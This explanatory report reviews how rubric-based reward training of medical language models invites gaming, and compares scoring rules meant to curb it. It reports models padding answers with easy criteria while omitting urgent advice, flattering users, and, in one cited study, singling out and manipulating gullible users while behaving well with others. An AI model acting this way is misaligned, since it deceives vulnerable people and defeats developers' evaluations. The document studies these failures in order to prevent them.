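User ratings can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A routine check of a few hundred conversations could easily miss this. A rubric reward doesn't depend on how gullible the reader is,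 so training doesn't reward the model for identifying gullible readers, and any bad habits it learns should show up in a random sample of answers.

Flattery can still earn a better grade when a model replaces users as the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that models trained to predict people's preferences also sometimes chose flattery over a correct answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the health model exploited a planted bias toward reassuring remarks sooner than any other bias. Criteria that name specific facts leave less room for flattery than a general rating does.

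A developer's tests before release can fail to detect both flattery and padding. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model rose from 0.21 to 0.32, but a developer could not have told from the score that the model's answers now contained more false statements.

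## Can better scoring rules prevent the gaming?

Better scoring rules reduce the gaming, but none of those tested clearly prevents it. In one experiment, giving points for complete groups of criteria instead of single ones undid almost two fifths of the damage that training had done to a model's score on physicians' criteria. Another reward also counts how many of an answer's sentences are necessary and correct, and a model grader usually preferred the resulting answers to those from before training. Language models did nearly all the judging in these studies, so clinicians might disagree with the results.

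### What a sum of criteria pays for

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the padding in trained models' answers mainly to missing penalties in the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes it to the way the points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub with the usual rubric reward, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways, each from 0 to 100. One score used the criteria written for each conversation, and the other used physicians' consensus criteria, which were held out from training.

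The first score, which the paper calls coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the held-out consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and from 62.5 to 29.5 in a model twice the size.

One test conversation consists of the message "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the referral in text. The second requires the answer either to ask for the facts that determine whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or to explain what to do in each likely case. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters, roughly four pages, and met neither criterion.

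The size of the fall depends on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores, agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though less well on complex responses. With a grader from the same family as the one used in training, the held-out score fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. The score fell with both graders, but 28 points may overstate the decline.

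The paper's explanation is that each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Suppose the right decision about urgency is worth 10 points and the model makes it in 50% of answers. Raising that to 60% would add an average of one point per answer. Suppose the model also includes each of two stock reminders, worth 3 points apiece, in 10% of answers. Always including both would add an average of 5.4 points. The reminders are also much easier to learn, so training will tend to produce them.

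Before training the model, the researchers tested this by editing its answers to 300 cases and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. The reward barely changed when they added a risky test that the patient didn't need (+0.3) or deleted the most important recommendation (−0.9). Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about a point, so those two small differences could be noise. A model could therefore leave out its main advice, name one more relevant item and still get a higher reward.

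### Same criteria, different rule

If the sum is to blame, changing how the criteria are combined should help even when their wording stays the same. The researchers retrained the model under several conditions, three times each:

| Training | Held-out physician criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
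| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The third row suggests that physicians are unlikely to fix a rubric by giving the important items more points. That run also removed the points for formatting and duplicate criteria, and the held-out score still didn't improve. Extra points for the key decision don't help much if the model can't reliably make that decision and can still earn the other points.

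The test of shorter answers is less conclusive than the paper suggests. Halving the length limit cut the average answer by 42%, to about 6,800 characters, but the untrained model's answers averaged only 3,000. Length may matter more below 6,800 characters. Still, the runs with a different rule scored better with answers of more than 10,000 characters, so length can't be the whole problem.

A penalty for drifting too far from the untrained model also raised the held-out score, to 49.3 at its strongest setting. But coverage at that setting was only 28.4, because the model had learned very little.

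A single overall score did as well as any other method in the table. Gunjal and colleagues tried essentially the same approach in 2025, so developers have had a partial remedy for over a year, though it hides the grader's reasoning.

### Groups that count only when complete

The paper's own proposal, ProRubric, keeps the reasoning more visible. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency or planning tests. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The grader then gives one verdict per group:

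score = weight of the groups that pass ÷ weight of all the groups

A group weighs as much as its criteria put together, with penalties counted as positive weights for avoiding the fault.

For the man with chest pain, one group could contain the instruction to call an ambulance (10 points) and the absence of false reassurance (8). The other could contain the explanation about heartburn (6) and the question about his medicines (4). Under its failure clause, the first group fails if the instruction to call an ambulance comes after other material. Answers A, B and C are the same as before, and answer E is new.

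| Answer | Sum | Groups, no clause | Groups with clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: only tells him to call an ambulance | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| B: explains and asks about medicines, but no ambulance | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| C: does all three, but gives false reassurance | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| E: does all three, with the ambulance in the ninth paragraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The one-sentence answer that could save his life now scores highest, but this result depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the sorting model had put the criteria for the ambulance, the explanation and the question about medicines together and left the one for false reassurance by itself, answer A would score 0.29 and answer C 0.71. The researchers' automatic checks ensure that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the groups make medical sense.

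In one example from the paper, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, while the new one has four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that doesn't send the user for urgent care can still score 174/233, or 0.75, by passing the other three groups. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital gets nothing for the emergency group if it doesn't tell them to avoid eating and drinking.

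#### Still below the untrained model

Training with ProRubric raised the held-out score from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. The trained model answered the message about the baby in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But its held-out score is still far below the untrained model's 54.1 and indistinguishable from the 36.7 obtained with one overall score. The failure clauses contributed about two points, which could be chance.

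In a repeat of the training with regular checks, the held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the sum, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric. By step 300 it had fallen to 23.8 under the sum and 35.3 under ProRubric. ProRubric slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because the groups' points are still added together and extra material can still complete another group. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's average. Deleting the key recommendation from an answer still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, probably because many of the untrained model's answers hadn't completed the recommendation's group anyway.

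It is less clear whether the trained model is worse overall. The untrained model did well on the consensus criteria partly by writing short, cautious answers that left out much of what the other criteria required. When two model graders compared answers without a rubric, one chose ProRubric's in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, and the other chose the untrained model's in about 80%.

A much simpler method, fine-tuning the untrained model to imitate example answers released with RubricHub, did better on both scores. It reached 66.3 on the held-out criteria, with coverage about the same as ProRubric's. The method still relied on rubrics, because each example was the best of six candidates according to a rubric, but choosing among six finished answers leaves little room for gaming. However, imitation needs good answers to copy, and the model's accuracy on MedQA exam questions fell by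 5.7 points, whereas ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

Adding one criterion, on whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, also raised the held-out score. It rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers don't count this as a success for their method because the new criterion measures almost the same thing as the test.

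ProRubric takes few resources to set up because the grouping happens once per question, but the researchers didn't measure the resources the grader used during training. Physicians wrote the held-out criteria, but no clinician compared the answers.

### Making some criteria depend on others

A stricter way to stop minor items from making up for a missed emergency is to give no credit to any answer that misses one. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any criterion marked safety-critical. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which failing one essential criterion cancels the score but partly meeting a single one does not.

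Under either rule, answer B would score zero for leaving out the ambulance. As with the lung cancer benchmark GAPS, answer C would lose its points only if someone had marked false reassurance as critical.

Zeros also make training harder. The models in *HealthCraft* often met 10 of 11 criteria and scored zero. If every answer to a question scores zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that question. *ProRubric* had the same problem when all of a question's criteria were in one group, because about two thirds of the sets of answers then had identical rewards.

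Wrongly marking a critical criterion as failed also wipes out the whole reward. *HealthCraft* reduces this risk because many of its critical criteria depend on whether the model placed a particular order, which a program can check in a log. It is harder to establish whether an answer conveys enough urgency.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a gentler rule in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. A language model works out in advance which criteria depend on others. An answer that misses a prerequisite keeps 60% of the credit it earns on a dependent criterion if the dependence is weak, 20% if it is strong, and none if the criterion makes no sense without the prerequisite. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining what to do while waiting for the ambulance. If that depends strongly on telling the man to call one, an answer that doesn't tell him to call would get 1 point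 instead of 5.

With this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 on a HealthBench subset, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum. When all credit was removed whenever a prerequisite was missing, the score was 54.6, worse than with the sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict rules remove deserved credit when the grader makes mistakes. This result seems to conflict with the one for grouped criteria, which are also strict but beat the sum. The two studies used different models, graders and dependencies, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

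Just stating the dependencies produces some of the improvement. When Lv and colleagues wrote them into the criteria and kept the plain sum, the average over three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the full method.

The extra calculation takes about four milliseconds per answer after grading. People who checked 180 of the dependencies thought 92% were valid, but they didn't look for missing ones. The method also can't penalize a wrong dose that no criterion covers.

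Human annotators preferred the new model's answers in 72.9% of the pairs they didn't call a tie. However, they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not their medical accuracy. They also compared the new model with one trained on the plain sum, so the result can't show whether either model was better than before training.

### Counting unnecessary and incorrect sentences

All these rules still mainly reward an answer for what it contains. In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu and colleagues also reward it for what it leaves out. They borrow two measures from search engines. Recall is the usual weighted share of criteria met, and precision is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

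A grader first splits the answer into sentences and identifies which ones helped to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among those sentences. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter of a unit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The grader also judges separately whether each sentence is correct. In the simplest version, the reward is

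reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 10 of them necessary and correct, and meets 40% of the criteria by weight. Its ordinary reward is 0.40 and its new reward is 0.44. The model then adds 20 sentences, only two of them necessary and correct, and the answer now meets 50% of the criteria. The ordinary reward rises to 0.50, but the new reward falls to 0.38 because precision has dropped from 50% to 30%.

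Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions with each reward, and GPT-5.4 graded the results:

| | Untrained | Sum of criteria | With precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 22.6% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Precision | 46.6% | 25.5% | 53.2% |
| Average length, characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 3,533 |
| Factual correctness (1–7) | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Overall quality (1–7) | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |
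| Preferred to the untrained model's answer | – | 3.1% | 68.0% |
| Same, on HealthBench | – | 7.1% | 74.1% |

In comparisons judged without a rubric, the trained model's answers now usually beat the untrained model's, and most of the gain in recall remained. Giving recall slightly more weight raised it to 35.8%, as high as under the ordinary reward, with precision of 49.0%. The model trained with precision in its reward also won 84.8% of comparisons under the study's second set of judging instructions.

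When a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it, the model trained on the sum answers, writes "Stay well!", and then starts again with an "additional note", "detailed information" and more detailed medication guidance, naming the same antihistamines each time. The model trained with precision answers once, though its answer covers five kinds of medicine and is still fairly long for the question.

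Simpler changes worked less well. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring necessary content and one requiring correct facts, left the preference rate at 4.3%. Rewarding the model whenever a grader preferred its answer to the untrained model's gave a preference rate of 65.4%, close to the precision method's result, but recall was only 27.5%. The precision method's advantage over this preference reward is therefore mostly that the trained model covers more of the rubric.

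#### Sentences the rubric didn't ask for

The method uses the rubric to determine whether a sentence is necessary, so it inherits the rubric's gaps. An answer might sensibly tell the man with chest pain to unlock his front door for the ambulance crew. If no criterion mentions this, the sentence counts as padding and lowers the reward, whereas under the ordinary sum it wouldn't change the score. Training for precision could therefore discourage useful advice that the physicians who wrote the rubric didn't think of.

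A reward based on the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of sentences that are necessary and correct) penalizes factual errors that no criterion covers, which the rules based on grouping and prerequisites can't do. But every incorrect sentence counts equally. Suppose 25 of an answer's 30 sentences are necessary and correct, and its recall is 50%. If one of the 25 now gives a lethal dose and recall stays the same, the reward falls from 0.625 to 0.615. The grader also has to recognize the error from its own knowledge, without the web searches that Farrow and colleagues used.

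The extra steps add work for the grader on every answer during training. No clinician judged the answers, and GPT-5.4's main instructions emphasized concise, accurate text, so its preferences may especially favour a method that trains for those qualities.

### Writing new criteria during training

Physicians can't predict every bad habit a model will develop, but a developer can look for new ones during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate this. For each question, another model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight. The training reward then includes these criteria. One of them rewards an answer for avoiding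 needlessly long lists.

This addresses missing criteria, and it worked fairly well on the general and science questions that Rezaei and colleagues used. On a general test, a grader preferred the model's answers to a standard set 55.0% of the time, up from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics. Scores on human-written criteria not used in training rose by about two points.

The method did much less for medical answers. When Ryu and colleagues tried it on their medical questions, recall reached 38.7%, the highest of any method they tested, but answers still averaged 8,736 characters. GPT-5.4 chose them over the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time, and 22.1% of the time on HealthBench. One likely reason is that the method gives every new criterion positive points and adds them to the same sum, so an answer that misses the points for being concise can make them up with another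 paragraph.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs eight comparisons and a round of removing duplicates for every question at every training step. A model, not a clinician, writes the new criteria, so a medical mistake in one could become a training target before anyone reads it. Model graders judged the results in both studies.

### Replacing the grader with a program

Some gaming works because a grader reads loosely and, for example, gives credit for an instruction that the answer only implies. A computer program applies the same test every time. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses language models to turn written criteria into short Python programs that look for particular words, structures or medical warning signs. A model writes each program once, and the program then scores answers without any model.

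The researchers gave the programs pairs of answers to HealthBench questions, one written by a physician and one that a model had written to fit the wrong rubric. The best program scored the physician's answer higher 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A model grader using the written criteria did so 52% of the time, and GPT-5.5 without any rubric did so 64% of the time. The test used a few general criteria for the whole benchmark instead of HealthBench's specific ones, so it is weak evidence of how well programs would check a specific fact.

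The programs' main advantage is speed, and the fastest ran about 192 times faster than the model grader. People can also inspect exactly how the programs calculate a score, which helped reveal that one program's stated maximum was 20 points when its parts added up to only 19.

Dhole and colleagues tested the programs only as graders, not as training rewards, and they warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without giving a better answer. For example, a program that looks for the word "ambulance" near the start of an answer would accept "You probably don't need an ambulance" unless its author had guarded against that. Physicians wrote half of the answers in the HealthBench test, but no clinician checked the programs' scores.

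### Taking points off for length

The simplest fix is the correction for length in OpenAI's 2026 HealthBench results. It takes almost no computation and addresses one specific problem, which is that a developer could otherwise raise its model's ranking by making the model write more.

A correction to test scores affects what a model learns only if the developer also includes it in the training reward or uses the corrected scores to choose between versions. The experiment with shorter answers suggests that this wouldn't prevent gaming by itself, because a model writing shorter answers can still meet the easy criteria and leave out the hard decision.

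Length is also a crude measure of padding, because it involves no clinical judgement about which sentences a patient could do without. A deduction based only on length penalizes an answer as much for saying when a baby's fever is an emergency as for a second reminder, of the same length, to consult a doctor.
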